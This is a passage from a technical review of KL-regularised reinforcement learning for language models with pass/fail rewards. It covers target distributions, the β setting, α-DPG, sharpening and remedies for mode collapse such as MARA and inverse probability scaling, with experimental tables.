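The first term on the right is zero only when q equals f. The filtered model is therefore the always-correct model closest to the base model, at a distance of −log s, which is 1.61 nats here. The model that always gives C is 1.90 nats away, and the one that always gives E is 4.61 nats away. At β = 0.01, the three models have objective values of 0.984, 0.981 and 0.954. The order stays the same however small β becomes, but the gaps shrink in proportion to β, so the training signal favouring the filtered model over the other two weakens.

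### Setting β by the pass rate

The pass rate of the tilted model, m, follows from the formula for Z. It is simplest in terms of odds:

m/(1 − m) = e^(1/β) × s/(1 − s)

Dymetman solves this for the β that produces a chosen pass rate:

β = 1 / ( log( m/(1 − m) ) + log( (1 − s)/s ) )

and gives the matching KL divergence from the base model:

KL(p_β || p) = m log(m/s) + (1 − m) log( (1 − m)/(1 − s) )

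For a target of 90%, the results depend heavily on the starting point:

| Base pass rate | β for a 90% pass rate | KL at 90% (nats) | KL at 100% (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.455 | 0.37 | 0.69 |
| 10% | 0.228 | 1.76 | 2.30 |
| 1% | 0.147 | 3.82 | 4.61 |
| 0.1% | 0.110 | 5.89 | 6.91 |

If the base model already passes 90% of the time, no tilt is needed and β is infinite. Dymetman therefore recommends choosing a target pass rate instead of β. A developer can estimate the base model's pass rate, s, by checking a batch of its outputs, then calculate β from the formula.

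In practice, a training set contains problems of very different difficulty, so the same β gives them different target pass rates. The β that raises a 10% pass rate to 90% raises 50% to 99%, 1% to 45%, and 0.1% to only 7.5%. These differences disappear at the very small values of β that developers often use. At β = 0.001, the tilt multiplies the odds of passing by e^1000, so the target distribution is practically identical to the filtered model on any problem that the base model has a realistic chance of solving.

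### A network that cannot represent the target

A real network may be unable to represent the filtered model. Dymetman points out that a language model can easily learn to repeat one correct answer, because it only has to memorise one token at each position. To match the filtered model, it must get the probabilities right at every point where correct answers branch. For some simple checks, no ordinary token-by-token model can do this.

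When β is small, the pass rate then outweighs everything else in the objective. In one of Dymetman's examples, three of five outputs pass, and the filtered model gives them probabilities of 0.20, 0.44 and 0.36. One candidate model has almost exactly these proportions and passes 93% of the time. Another produces the third output 88% of the time and passes 98% of the time. The second candidate is much further from the filtered model, but its objective value is higher at any β below about 0.064.

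Dymetman tested what this does to training with a model small enough for exact calculation. Each output is a sequence of three tokens, each 0, 1 or 2, so there are 27 possible sequences. The nine sequences whose first and last tokens match pass the check. The base model has slightly uneven random probabilities and passes about 35% of the time. The fine-tuned model is a bigram model, in which each token depends only on the one before it. Because the last token cannot depend directly on the first, the bigram model cannot represent the filtered model.

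Starting as close to the base model as a bigram model allows, gradient ascent on the KL-regularised objective gave these results:

| β | Entropy (nats) | Most common sequences |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.52 | 000 (37%), the rest spread over about 19 sequences |
| 0.2 | 1.10 | 000 (63%), 111 (20%), 222 (14%) |
| 0.1 | 0.22 | 000 (97%), 020 (1.7%), 010 (0.5%) |
| 0.05 | 0.06 | 000 (99.3%) |
| 0.01 | 0.04 | 000 (99.6%) |

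The filtered model's entropy is about 2.0 nats. At the smallest values of β, about 67% of the trained model's probability would have to move to match the filtered model. Dymetman found another bigram model for which this share is 37%. The pattern was the same for eight random base models.

However, the bigram model with the lowest forward KL from the filtered model passes only 39% of the time, barely more often than the base model. A bigram model that always passes can produce at most three different sequences, because the middle token has to determine what the first one was. A bigram model therefore has to lose some variety to reach a high pass rate.

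That limit explains the fall to three sequences but not the fall from three to one. A bigram model can produce 000, 111 and 222 in the base model's proportions and always pass. It has a lower KL divergence from the base model than a model that always produces 000, so it has a higher objective value at every positive β. Gradient ascent evidently got stuck at a worse solution. Dymetman saw the same problem in a larger model that could represent the filtered model exactly. At small β, the larger model collapsed when training began from the base model, but much less when training began from a solution for a moderate β.

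### Training toward the filtered model directly

Developers who want the filtered model, f, could try to minimise the divergence from it without using β. The reverse KL, KL(q || f), cannot be the loss because it is infinite whenever q gives any probability to a failing output, as ordinary language models always do. The forward KL, KL(f || q), is finite, and developers already minimise it when they generate answers from the base model, keep those that pass and train on them.

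Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, use a family of measures called α-divergences, which run from the forward KL at α = 0 to the reverse KL at α = 1. Their method, α-DPG, samples answers from the current model and gives each one the weight

( f(x)/q(x) )^(1 − α) − 1

Training then raises or lowers an answer's probability according to how its weight compares with the average for the same problem. A failing answer has a weight of −1. A correct answer that the filtered model gives eight times as often as the current model has a weight of 7 at α = 0, 1.8 at α = 0.5 and almost zero at α = 0.999. A low α therefore favours correct answers that the current model gives much less often than the filtered model does. With α close to 1, every correct answer gets nearly the same weight, as in ordinary training on a pass/fail reward. The team caps the weights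 at 10, because a few rare answers would otherwise make training unstable.

The setting determines which kind of error matters more. The figures below follow from a formula that Kruszewski and colleagues prove, which splits the divergence into a charge for failing answers and a charge for getting the proportions of correct answers wrong:

| α | Failing 10% of the time | Never giving one of two equally likely correct answers |
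|---|---|---|
| Approaching 0 | 0.11 | Infinite |
| 0.5 | 0.21 | 1.17 |
| 0.99 | 10.0 | 0.70 |

The experiments tested the method on proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The base model was DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-SFT, which has 7 billion parameters. About 10,000 solvable problems came from a public collection, and 200 of them were held back for testing. Pass@1 is the chance that a single attempt succeeds, and pass@256 is the share of problems the model solves at least once in 256 attempts.

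Most of the baselines closely resemble GRPO. The GRPO runs use Dr. GRPO, a variant that does not divide rewards by their standard deviation. RLOO, ReMax and GPG differ mainly in how they compute the average they compare each reward to. Pass@k training rewards success across a group of attempts, and another baseline adds a bonus for unlikely correct proofs.

| Model | Pass@1 (%) | Pass@256 (%) |
|---|---|---|
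| Base model | 55.3 | 86.5 |
| GRPO, β = 0 | 70.0 | 81.0 |
| GRPO, β = 0.1 | 60.7 | 87.0 |
| RLOO | 70.5 | 81.5 |
| ReMax | 69.5 | 84.5 |
| GPG | 71.8 | 81.0 |
| Pass@k training | 55.9 | 87.5 |
| GRPO with bonus for unlikely proofs | 67.7 | 86.0 |
| α-DPG, α = 0 | 61.8 | 88.0 |
| α-DPG, α = 0.25 | 62.0 | 88.5 |
| α-DPG, α = 0.5 | 62.8 | 86.5 |
| α-DPG, α = 0.9 | 67.0 | 86.0 |
| α-DPG, α = 0.96 | 69.6 | 86.0 |
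| α-DPG, α = 0.997 | 72.2 | 83.5 |
| α-DPG, α = 0.999 | 71.7 | 81.5 |

Raising α increases accuracy and reduces coverage, as the theory predicts. The base model catches up with GRPO after about 16 attempts per problem and then overtakes it. GRPO without a penalty made many medium and hard problems easy, but the trained model could no longer solve some others within 256 attempts. With α = 0.25, this happened with only three problems.

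Each test problem accounts for half a percentage point, so the best α-DPG model solved only four more problems than the base model with 256 attempts at each. Its lead over GRPO without a penalty is more convincing, at 15 problems. GRPO with β = 0.1 comes within three problems of the α-DPG model at nearly the same pass@1, so a stronger KL penalty achieves much of the same effect. The results also come from only one task and one base model.

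None of these models is close to the filtered model, which would have a pass@1 of 100% on every problem that the base model can solve. Even at β = 0.1, the tilt would raise a pass rate of 1% to 99.6%. The runs were short, with roughly ten proofs per problem in the GRPO and α-DPG runs, so a proof that the base model finds 1% of the time would usually not have been sampled. The table therefore shows more about how the losses behave early in training than about their optima.

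### Recipes without a KL penalty

Many recipes for training against a pass/fail check set β to zero, which removes the KL penalty. *DAPO* (2025), an open training recipe from ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong, contrasts this training with RLHF, where developers want to adjust the model's behaviour without moving it far from where it started. It argues that a model learning to reason at length has to move far from its starting point, so the penalty is unnecessary. Dymetman similarly summarises the case made for both DAPO and Dr. GRPO, which is that the penalty is too conservative for long reasoning.

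The need for the penalty also depends on the type of reward. A learned reward model can give high scores to bad outputs, and the penalty limits the damage, but a correct final answer is much harder to fake. Lambert gives this as the reason the penalty plays a smaller role with verifiable rewards, and Kruszewski and colleagues give the same reason for their default of β = 0. *UloRL* (2025), a later recipe for training on very long outputs, follows DAPO in dropping the term. Dropping it also saves memory and speeds up improvement, as mentioned earlier for other recipes.

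The DAPO recipe, which omits the KL penalty, raised Qwen2.5-32B from almost nothing to 50% on AIME 2024, a difficult school mathematics contest. The team's plain GRPO run had reached 30%. The team tested five other changes one after another, such as looser clipping and discarding problems that the model always or never solves, but did not separately test removing the KL penalty. The result therefore shows that training can succeed without the penalty, but not that keeping it would have lowered the score.

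Dymetman's formula gives some reason to doubt that correctness requires a large departure from the base model. For a problem that the base model solves 1% of the time, a model can always be right with a KL divergence from the base model of only 4.6 nats over the whole answer, which lowers the objective by less than 0.005 at β = 0.001. The penalty becomes significant when the model also changes how it writes, for instance by adding thousands of tokens of self-checking that the base model would rarely produce.

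Without a KL penalty, all models that always answer correctly score equally, so the objective doesn't favour those that keep the base model's mix of correct answers. Once every sampled answer to a problem passes, the rewards are all equal and the problem provides no gradient. DAPO drops such problems and keeps sampling until every problem in the batch provides a gradient.

### How far models move without a penalty

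A model trained without the penalty does not necessarily move arbitrarily far from the starting model. Lambert shows a public GRPO run on a 7-billion-parameter model with β = 0. The KL divergence from the starting model rose at first and then fluctuated, while the reward kept increasing.

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, compared this kind of training with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate answers written by someone else. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions and the use of software tools, and a 7-billion-parameter robot model on picking up a can. For reinforcement learning, they used GRPO with a pass/fail reward and no KL term. They trained dozens of models with different settings, then measured accuracy on the new task and on unrelated older tasks. Among models with the same accuracy on the new task, those trained by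 reinforcement learning had lost much less accuracy on the older tasks.

The amount of forgetting tracked the KL divergence from the base model on the new task's prompts. To study this, Shenfeld and colleagues trained a small network to tell whether a pictured digit is even or odd. The network answers with a digit, and any even digit counts as correct for an even picture. As with C, D and E above, many distributions are therefore always correct. A curve fitted to the forward KL, KL(p || q), explained 96% of the variation in forgetting. The reverse KL explained 93%, and measures of weight change explained between 34% and 58%.

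They also calculated the always-correct labels closest to the base model and trained a network to imitate them. If distance is measured by KL(q || p), these labels come from what this report calls the filtered model. That network forgot even less than the ones trained by reinforcement learning, so the advantage of reinforcement learning seems to come from the distribution it reaches rather than the algorithm itself.

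Two features could explain why reinforcement learning ends up closer to the base model than supervised fine-tuning does: it trains on the model's own answers, and it learns from wrong answers as well as right ones. Shenfeld and colleagues tested these separately on the chemistry questions and found that the first is what matters. A method that reinforces only the model's own correct answers stayed about as close to the base model as GRPO, while a method that uses both right and wrong answers from outside sources behaved like supervised fine-tuning.

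Their theoretical explanation builds on the filtered model. Keeping only the current model's correct answers gives the always-correct distribution closest to that model, and training then moves the network toward this distribution. They prove that repeating these two steps leads to the always-correct model nearest the starting point. The proof assumes that if the network can represent two distributions, it can also represent any mixture of them, which is not generally true of neural networks.

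Ordinary gradient steps can also lead to a model other than the filtered one, because they favour replies that are already common. One example is the five-reply model with C, D and E passing, one adjustable score per reply and β = 0. By the time 88% of its replies pass, C makes up 96% of the passing replies, compared with 75% in the filtered model. Eventually it gives only C. Its KL divergence from the base model is then 1.90 nats, only slightly more than the filtered model's 1.61, so a model can lose nearly all its variety while its KL divergence stays low.

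KL divergence was less closely linked to forgetting outside the digit experiment. In Shenfeld and colleagues' language models, the fitted curve explained 71% of the variation in forgetting. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) confirms that GRPO changes the model less and causes less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning. But across all its models, methods and datasets, it reports a correlation of only 0.52 between KL divergence and forgetting, and some models with a larger divergence forgot less.

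These findings are compatible with the claim in *DAPO* that reasoning models move far from their starting point. Shenfeld and colleagues show that reinforcement learning moves a model less than supervised fine-tuning does for the same gain, but the total distance can still be large. They tested moderate-sized models and say that the behaviour of the largest ones is unknown.

### Does sharpening the base model explain the gains?

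If the optimum only reweights the base model, perhaps the reward is not needed. Distribution sharpening makes a model favour outputs it already considers likely, by raising its probabilities to a power k above 1 and rescaling:

q(x) ∝ p(x)^k

Sharpening a model's distribution uses no information about which answers are correct. Some researchers have argued that sharpening accounts for much of reinforcement learning's gains, partly because sampling from a sharpened model can greatly improve its scores on mathematics.

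Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie (2026), in *Beyond Distribution Sharpening*, tested this by running both kinds of training in the same program. One run used only correctness as the reward, with β = 0. Another used only log p(x), so its optimum always gives the base model's most likely output. A third group combined the two, with the target

q(x) ∝ p(x)^k exp( r(x)/β )

At k = 1, this is the ordinary reward-tilted distribution. As β falls to zero, it becomes a filtered version of the sharpened base model. The experiments also included two methods that need no training: beam search, which looks for a highly likely output, and power sampling, which approximates a draw from the sharpened distribution.

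The table gives pass@1 in per cent, for the final version of each trained model unless it says otherwise:

| Method | Qwen2.5-3B, Math-500 | Qwen2.5-3B, Minerva | Qwen3-4B, AIME 2024 | Qwen3-4B, AIME 2025 | Qwen3-4B, HMMT 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 58.3 | 23.0 | 29.5 | 27.6 | 9.4 |
| Beam search | 69.2 | 24.6 | 30.0 | 26.7 | 6.7 |
| Power sampling, k = 4 | 65.8 | 30.7 | 27.6 | 24.4 | 6.9 |
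| Trained on log p, best version | 63.5 | 25.2 | 35.4 | 28.5 | 13.6 |
| Trained on log p, final version | 19.6 | 10.4 | 12.0 | 19.9 | 4.9 |
| Trained on correctness, β = 0 | 66.9 | 27.2 | 40.9 | 32.2 | 16.6 |
| Tilt, k = 1, β = 0.01 | 64.0 | 25.7 | 36.9 | 29.3 | 12.1 |
| Tilt, k = 1, β = 0.0001 | 66.9 | 26.7 | 45.3 | 35.8 | 16.0 |
| Tilt, k = 1.25, β = 0.0001 | 66.7 | 26.6 | 44.2 | 32.2 | 18.1 |

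On the two easier tests, sharpening without training matched or beat training on correctness. On the three harder contests, beam search and power sampling usually made results worse and never helped much, while training on correctness improved results on all three.

Power sampling's scores probably understate what exact sharpening could do, because the sampler was evidently inaccurate. At k = 1 it should reproduce the base model, but it scored 47.7% on Math-500 and 22.4% on AIME 2024, compared with the base model's 58.3% and 29.5%.

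Training with log p as the reward improved the models at first, then made them much worse even as the reward kept rising. Every extra token lowers a text's log-probability, so shorter texts tend to get a higher reward, and the optimum is a reply that stops almost immediately. When Mittal and colleagues removed the incentive to be brief by computing the probability over a fixed number of tokens, the final Qwen2.5-3B model scored 60.0% on Math-500 instead of 19.6%.

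The same bias explains some failures among the combined runs. Suppose a full correct solution has a log-probability of −100 and a short wrong reply has a log-probability of −10. With k = 4 and β = 0.01, the correct solution gets a bonus of 1/β = 100, so its exponent is −400 + 100 = −300. The short reply's exponent is −40, so the target gives the wrong answer a higher probability. At β = 0.0001, the bonus is 10,000, and the correct solution becomes far more probable than the wrong reply. In the experiments at k = 4, Qwen2.5-3B scored 19.4% on Math-500 with the larger β and 65.6% with the smaller one.

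For the ordinary tilt, k = 1, the exact targets at β = 0.01 and β = 0.0001 are almost identical, since even the larger value multiplies the odds of passing by e^100. The gap between 36.9% and 45.3% on AIME 2024 must therefore come from how training proceeds or what the network can represent. Each of the three contests also has only 30 problems, so one problem changes a score by 3.3 percentage points. The small differences between β = 0 and β = 0.0001, or between k = 1 and k = 1.25, are therefore hard to interpret.

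Mittal and colleagues conclude that sharpening cannot account for all the gains from training on correctness, and the results on the harder contests support this conclusion. It does not rule out that the gains come from reweighting the base model by correctness instead of by likelihood. The tilt does exactly this, and the tilted runs did as well as the run with β = 0. If the base model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, the filtered model solves it every time, using only answers that the base model could have produced.

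Giving the base model more attempts helps to distinguish reweighting from new ability. On AIME 2024, the base model solved 45.6% of problems at least once in 16 attempts, and the model trained on correctness solved 66.7%. Reweighting alone could produce such a rise, because increasing a problem's success rate from 1% to 20% increases its chance of being solved in 16 attempts from 15% to 97%. In the Lean experiment, Kruszewski and colleagues allowed 256 attempts, and the base model solved more problems than the model trained with GRPO without a penalty. This would be expected if training had mostly reweighted proofs that the base model could already find and lost some of the rare ones.

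## Loss of diversity: does the target or the training cause it?

Fine-tuned models often give less varied answers than their base models. In the Lean experiment, for example, GRPO without a penalty made single attempts more accurate, but the fine-tuned model failed to prove some theorems that the base model could. The extreme case is mode collapse, where nearly all the probability ends up on a few of the good outputs.

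Researchers disagree about whether diversity is lost because the target is narrow or because training misses the target, and the two problems need different fixes. Korbak and colleagues blamed reward maximisation without a KL penalty and held that the penalty prevents collapse. GX-Chen and colleagues argue that the optimum of the penalised objective is often collapsed too. Kruszewski and colleagues defend the target and blame the use of reverse KL to approximate it with a network of limited capacity.

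### How a target can be concentrated

GX-Chen and colleagues call a target multimodal if it gives every high-reward output a high probability. When β is small, slight differences in reward are enough to prevent this. In the earlier example, a reward gap of 0.1 at β = 0.001 became a probability ratio of e¹⁰⁰. Replacing the KL penalty with an entropy bonus doesn't help, because the optimum is still exponential in the reward.

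Their two-mode simulation, described earlier, also shows how narrow the useful range of β can be. The base log-probability is −4.05 for the first mode, with a reward of 0.75, and −5.95 for the second, with a reward of 1.0. The base model therefore favours the first by e^1.90, or 6.7 to 1, and the switch comes at β = 0.25/1.90 = 0.132:

| β | First mode to second mode |
|---|---|
| Base model | 6.7 to 1 |
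| 1 | 5.2 to 1 |
| 0.15 | 1.3 to 1 |
| 0.132 | 1 to 1 |
| 0.10 | 1 to 1.8 |
| 0.05 | 1 to 22 |
| 0.01 | 1 to 10 billion |

The probabilities of the two modes are within a factor of two of each other only when β is between about 0.10 and 0.21. With three or more modes, usually no β balances them all.

When all correct answers receive the same reward, as with a pass/fail check, the target keeps the ratios between their base-model probabilities at every β. If the base model strongly favours one correct answer, the target does too.

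However, this second argument explains only why a target may be concentrated. It does not explain why a model loses variety, because the target keeps all the variety that the base model had among its correct answers. The target also raises the pass rate on every problem that the base model sometimes solves, so it cannot account for the theorems that GRPO stopped proving. In their conference abstract, GX-Chen and colleagues attribute collapse to the objective "regardless of the policy optimization algorithm used". They are right when rewards are unequal and β is small, but when rewards are equal, they are right only if the base model was already lopsided.

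### Why a forward-KL penalty is not forward-KL matching

The forward KL has a reputation for covering all the modes of a distribution, so it seems a natural replacement for the usual penalty. The objective becomes expected reward minus β KL(p || q). Its derivative with respect to q(x) is r(x) + β p(x)/q(x), which at the optimum must equal the same constant Λ for every output. Solving for q gives the formula that Tang and Munos derived for GRPO's misplaced penalty:

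q(x) = β p(x) / ( Λ − r(x) )

This optimum is less extreme than the exponential tilt, but it can still be concentrated. Suppose the base model has two equally likely outputs, with rewards of 1 and 0.9. At β = 0.001, the forward penalty makes the first output 200 times as likely as the second, compared with e¹⁰⁰ times under the usual penalty. If the rewards are equal, the outputs again keep their base-model ratio at every β.

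The forward penalty also does not stop the model from producing outputs outside the support of p, because KL(p || q) sums only over outputs that the base model can produce. GX-Chen and colleagues show that if a better output exists outside that support, the optimal q can assign it positive probability when β is small enough.

Methods such as GDC do something else, which is to minimise KL(h || q) for a fixed target h. The derivative of −KL(h || q) is h(x)/q(x). For the penalised objective to push the model in the same direction, h would have to be

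h(x) = β p(x) + ( r(x) + c ) q(x)

for some constant c. Unless the reward is constant, this "target" contains q and changes whenever the model changes. The mode-covering reputation of forward-KL matching therefore does not carry over to a forward-KL penalty.

### MARA: changing the reward to get an even target

GX-Chen and colleagues' remedy, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), uses the condition for two outputs to be equally likely. The developer chooses a threshold τ for a good output and an anchor z, the good output with the highest base probability. The new reward is

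r′(x) = r(x) if r(x) < τ

r′(x) = r(z) + β ( log p(z) − log p(x) ) if r(x) ≥ τ

Substituting this into the tilt formula cancels p(x) for every good output, leaving p(z) exp(r(z)/β). All good outputs therefore have the same probability, while the others keep their usual weights before rescaling. In training, each step works on one batch:

1. Sample a batch of outputs from the current model and compute their rewards.
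2. Among those with a reward of at least τ, take the one with the highest base probability as the anchor.
3. Replace the reward of each good output using the formula, and leave the other rewards alone.
4. Update the model as usual, with the KL penalty still in place.

In the five-reply model, suppose C, D and E count as good, so τ = 2 and C is the anchor. At β = 0.25, MARA gives each of them a probability of 0.33, whereas the ordinary tilt gives E 0.93. But the average reward falls from 3.92 to 2.97, because MARA discards all reward differences above the threshold. For example, it replaces E's reward of 4 with 2.68. With a pass/fail reward, all good replies have the same reward, so this loss does not occur.

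Long texts are another difficulty, because a correct solution can be padded in countless ways. Most possible texts that end in the right answer are therefore long and rambling, and an exactly uniform target would put nearly all its probability on them. In practice, a model that starts from p will rarely sample such texts, so MARA's usefulness may depend partly on stopping training well short of the optimum.

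### The "1 or 2" task

GX-Chen and colleagues tested the method on a task with only two correct answers. They asked Qwen2.5-3B to pick 1 or 2 uniformly at random and to write the number in a given format. Either number in the right format earned a reward of 1, and anything else earned 0. They repeated the training with several values of β and several random seeds.

With the ordinary KL penalty, most runs learned the format, but all except one collapsed to a single number. Most of the collapsed runs produced only 1, which was more likely under the base model. With MARA, many runs learned the format and still produced the two numbers about equally often. MARA also gave more varied answers at the same accuracy with a forward-KL penalty.

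The ordinary target cannot explain this collapse by itself. If the base model produces 1 twice as often as 2, the target assigns 1 two thirds of the probability of correct answers at every β. It would assign nearly all of that probability to 1 only if the base model almost never produced 2. The runs that settled on 2 also moved toward the answer that is less likely under the target.

Korbak and colleagues are therefore right about the target here, because the penalty keeps both numbers in the optimum. But nearly every run lost one of them, so if they claim that adding the penalty is enough, they are wrong. Training failed to approximate the target, a possibility their own distinction between choosing a target and approximating it allows for.

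Kruszewski and colleagues give a two-part explanation. The first part is that a limited network, unable to match the target, covers only a few of its modes. Dymetman's bigram model shows that this can happen, but Qwen can represent an uneven mixture of two one-digit answers, since the MARA runs produced a nearly even one with the same network. The second part is that reverse KL causes bad training dynamics, because when β is small, the reward dominates the gradient and little is left to preserve variety. This fits the result much better. Kruszewski and colleagues say that they have not separated the two effects, and propose raising α gradually during training to see whether the training path matters.

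### How training overshoots the target

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, derive the path of a model with one adjustable score per output. When training maximises expected reward alone, the ratio of two probabilities changes at the rate

d/dt log( q(x)/q(y) ) = q(x) a(x) − q(y) a(y)

where a is an output's reward minus the current average. Two correct answers have the same a, so the more likely one pulls ahead, as reply C did in the previous section.

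Suppose the base model answers "1" in 30% of its replies, answers "2" in 20%, and gets the format wrong in the other 50%. The filtered model answers "1" 60% of the time. If training follows the equation with β = 0, "1" makes up 83% of the correct replies by the time 99% of replies are correct. The drift slows as errors disappear, because a approaches zero, so training on the average gradient takes a very long time to eliminate "2" completely.

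Random sampling can complete the loss of diversity. In *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026) derive the same drift for GRPO and add the effect of small batches. A rare answer that is missing from the batch gets no credit, and loses probability as the others gain. In a small simulation, they found that GRPO collapsed onto one answer even when all the correct answers started out equally likely, and that chance determined which one. Chance would also explain why some of the "1 or 2" runs settled on 2.

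A KL penalty pulls the ratio back toward the base model's, but the pull is proportional to β and weakens as the rarer answer disappears. It is also zero at the start of training, when q equals p. MARA pulls toward an even split from the first step, which may be why it works on this task even though the original target was not collapsed. Its success shows that changing the target can prevent collapse, but it doesn't show that the original target caused the collapse.

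Sinha and colleagues go further, claiming that collapse is inevitable whatever the regularisation. Their equation doesn't support this, because it leaves out the gradient of the KL penalty. With exact gradients and a positive β, the tilted distribution is a stable optimum, and if all correct answers earn equal reward, it keeps every one of them. In practice, β may be too small to keep the model near that optimum despite drift and sampling noise.

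*Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning* (2025) draws a related distinction between a selection bias, in which likelier correct answers have a better chance of being reinforced, and a reinforcement bias, in which they gain more probability in proportion to their base probability. The reinforcement bias alone leaves the ratios between correct answers unchanged. If two answers start at 6% and 2% and both triple, the ratio is still 3 to 1. The selection bias is what makes a model less varied than its target.

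Harder tasks also show signs of this overshoot. When Kruszewski and colleagues drew 16 proofs of one theorem from their GRPO model, all 16 were identical. If that proof had made up 80% of the filtered model's output, 16 draws from it would all give that proof only about 3% of the time. However, this is only one theorem, and the base model may have favoured that proof even more strongly.

### MARA on chat and molecules

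The results are less dramatic when there are many possible answers. GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on chat prompts with a learned reward model, then used a different reward model to score its answers to creative questions. They added MARA to RLOO, the policy-gradient method in the third row, and set the threshold at an upper percentile of the rewards in each batch.

| Model | Training reward | Test reward | Variety of word sequences | Variety of meaning | Distinct answers out of 10 |
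|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.94 | 1.17 | 0.413 | 0.220 | 4.01 |
| GRPO | 14.80 | 1.32 | 0.497 | 0.193 | 3.96 |
| RLOO | 15.56 | 1.28 | 0.514 | 0.192 | 3.88 |
| MARA, reverse KL | 15.42 | 1.45 | 0.543 | 0.186 | 4.14 |
| MARA, forward KL | 15.33 | 1.60 | 0.568 | 0.193 | 4.62 |

MARA's test rewards are higher than RLOO's, but its training rewards are slightly lower. Its gain in the number of distinct answers is within the margin of error for the reverse KL and somewhat clearer for the forward KL. Its answers are no more varied in meaning than RLOO's, and all the trained models' answers are less varied in meaning than the base model's.

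They also applied MARA to a model that designs drug molecules. The reward combined simulated binding to a protein with several practical requirements, including a plausible way to make the molecule. In the ALL-AMIDE version, every step of the synthesis had to use one common type of reaction. The baseline, REINVENT, is an established reinforcement learning method for this work. Each run could evaluate 10,000 molecules, and the table counts the different ones with a reward above a threshold, along with the number of structurally distinct groups:

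| Task and threshold | REINVENT, molecules | MARA, molecules | REINVENT, groups | MARA, groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SYNTH, 0.80 | 6,569 ± 186 | 6,834 ± 78 | 67 | 59 |
| SYNTH, 0.85 | 1,614 ± 407 | 1,796 ± 210 | 7 | 6 |
| ALL-AMIDE, 0.80 | 5,433 ± 184 | 5,635 ± 249 | 35 | 36 |
| ALL-AMIDE, 0.85 | 1,098 ± 88 | 1,235 ± 130 | 8 | 8 |

MARA finds slightly more good molecules, but they do not cover more structural groups, and on the first task they cover fewer. An even distribution over individual molecules doesn't guarantee structural variety, because many of them may be near copies. MARA's advantage in number also depends on how heavily training weights the reward. At twice the weight used in the table, REINVENT found more molecules than MARA in three of the four comparisons.

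### Dividing rewards by how often an answer appears

Sinha and colleagues propose a different remedy, inverse probability scaling, which divides each output's reward by the model's current probability of producing it. This cancels the extra credit that common answers get from appearing in more samples. The stationary distribution is then proportional to the reward itself:

q(x) = r(x) / Σ r

For the five replies, this gives probabilities of 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. The base model has no influence unless the developer adds a KL penalty, and the rewards cannot be negative. Because each output's probability is proportional to its reward, many mediocre outputs can together outweigh a good one. If one output has a reward of 1 and a thousand others have a reward of 0.01, the best output appears only 9% of the time. With a pass/fail reward, the distribution is uniform over the correct outputs.

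In the single-choice model that Sinha and colleagues analyse, the update is exactly the gradient for minimising the forward KL from this distribution to q. The method therefore changes both the target and the divergence, so we cannot tell from its success which of the two caused the loss of diversity.

The practical version estimates each outcome's probability from a group of samples. If one answer appears in 12 of 16 samples and another in 4, it multiplies their rewards by 1.33 and 4. A floor on the estimated probability stops very rare answers from getting enormous weights. Sinha and colleagues tested this version with GRPO on HypoSpace, a set of puzzles with many valid answers, using the 4-billion-parameter Gemma-3 model. They scored the trained model by the share of all valid answers it produced over repeated sampling. FlowRL is another method that trains toward a distribution instead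 of maximising reward.

| Puzzle | GRPO | FlowRL | GRPO with inverse probability scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal graphs that fit a set of observations | 16.0% | 12.8% | 43.9% |
| Block structures that match a view from above | 31.6% | 26.9% | 90.0% |
| Logical expressions that fit a set of data | 9.5% | 10.7% | 60.7% |

These are by far the largest gains in this section. The tasks suit the method well because the program can check whether two answers are the same. The size of the gain depends on the settings. On the causal puzzles, groups of four samples scored only 17.6%, and with the floor at 0.2, groups of 16, 32 and 64 scored 43.9%, 25.6% and 42.2%.

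If every sample in a group is different, all have the same estimated frequency, so the scaling doesn't change their relative rewards. Applying it to long mathematical solutions would first require a way to group similar ones. Sinha and colleagues also report large gains over REINVENT in molecule design, such as 1,580 good molecules against 418. But they also replaced REINVENT's learning rule with GRPO, so the scaling may explain little of the gain.

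Lochab and colleagues apply a similar idea to mathematics. Their method, UCPO, keeps the total credit that GRPO gives to correct answers but shifts it toward those the model produces too rarely. The target is an even spread over correct answers, which they argue is more robust. If replies C, D and E are correct and C later stops working, the filtered model still succeeds 25% of the time, while an even spread succeeds two thirds of the time. Across three models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, single-attempt accuracy stayed competitive with GRPO's. The largest gain was 10 percentage points on AIME 2024 with 64 attempts, or three problems out of 30.

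### Changing the divergence

In *The Choice of Divergence*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) blame reverse KL for the loss of diversity. They replace it only on prompts that the base model already handles well. Before training, they sample eight answers to each prompt from the base model. If at least six are correct (seven for the Qwen models), they train on the stored correct answers using the forward KL or the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric measure that compares each distribution with the average of the two. On the other prompts, they train with the ordinary reward and no divergence penalty.

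On the mastered prompts there is no reward term, so the forward-KL version is true forward-KL matching, which in effect trains the model to retain what it had already learned. GX-Chen and colleagues' objection therefore does not apply there.

Li and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to write database queries in SQL. Bird is the test set for the training task, Spider uses other databases, and the mathematics column averages six tests that allow between 8 and 64 attempts. A greedy answer uses the most likely token at every step.

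| Method | Bird, greedy | Bird, 16 attempts | Spider, greedy | Spider, 16 attempts | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 42.4 | 75.0 | 71.0 | 93.2 | 60.35 |
| GRPO, no penalty | 58.5 | 67.7 | 73.0 | 80.6 | 52.37 |
| Reverse KL | 60.0 | 71.8 | 71.0 | 80.6 | 48.45 |
| Forward KL on mastered prompts | 60.4 | 71.6 | 77.4 | 85.7 | 60.98 |
| Jensen–Shannon on mastered prompts | 62.8 | 72.4 | 76.0 | 84.1 | 60.23 |

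The new penalties preserve far more of the model's ability on tasks outside the training set. But on Bird itself, reverse KL does as well as forward KL with 16 attempts, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that reverse KL is a primary cause of collapse. With 16 attempts, all the trained models in the table also score below the base model on both SQL tests.

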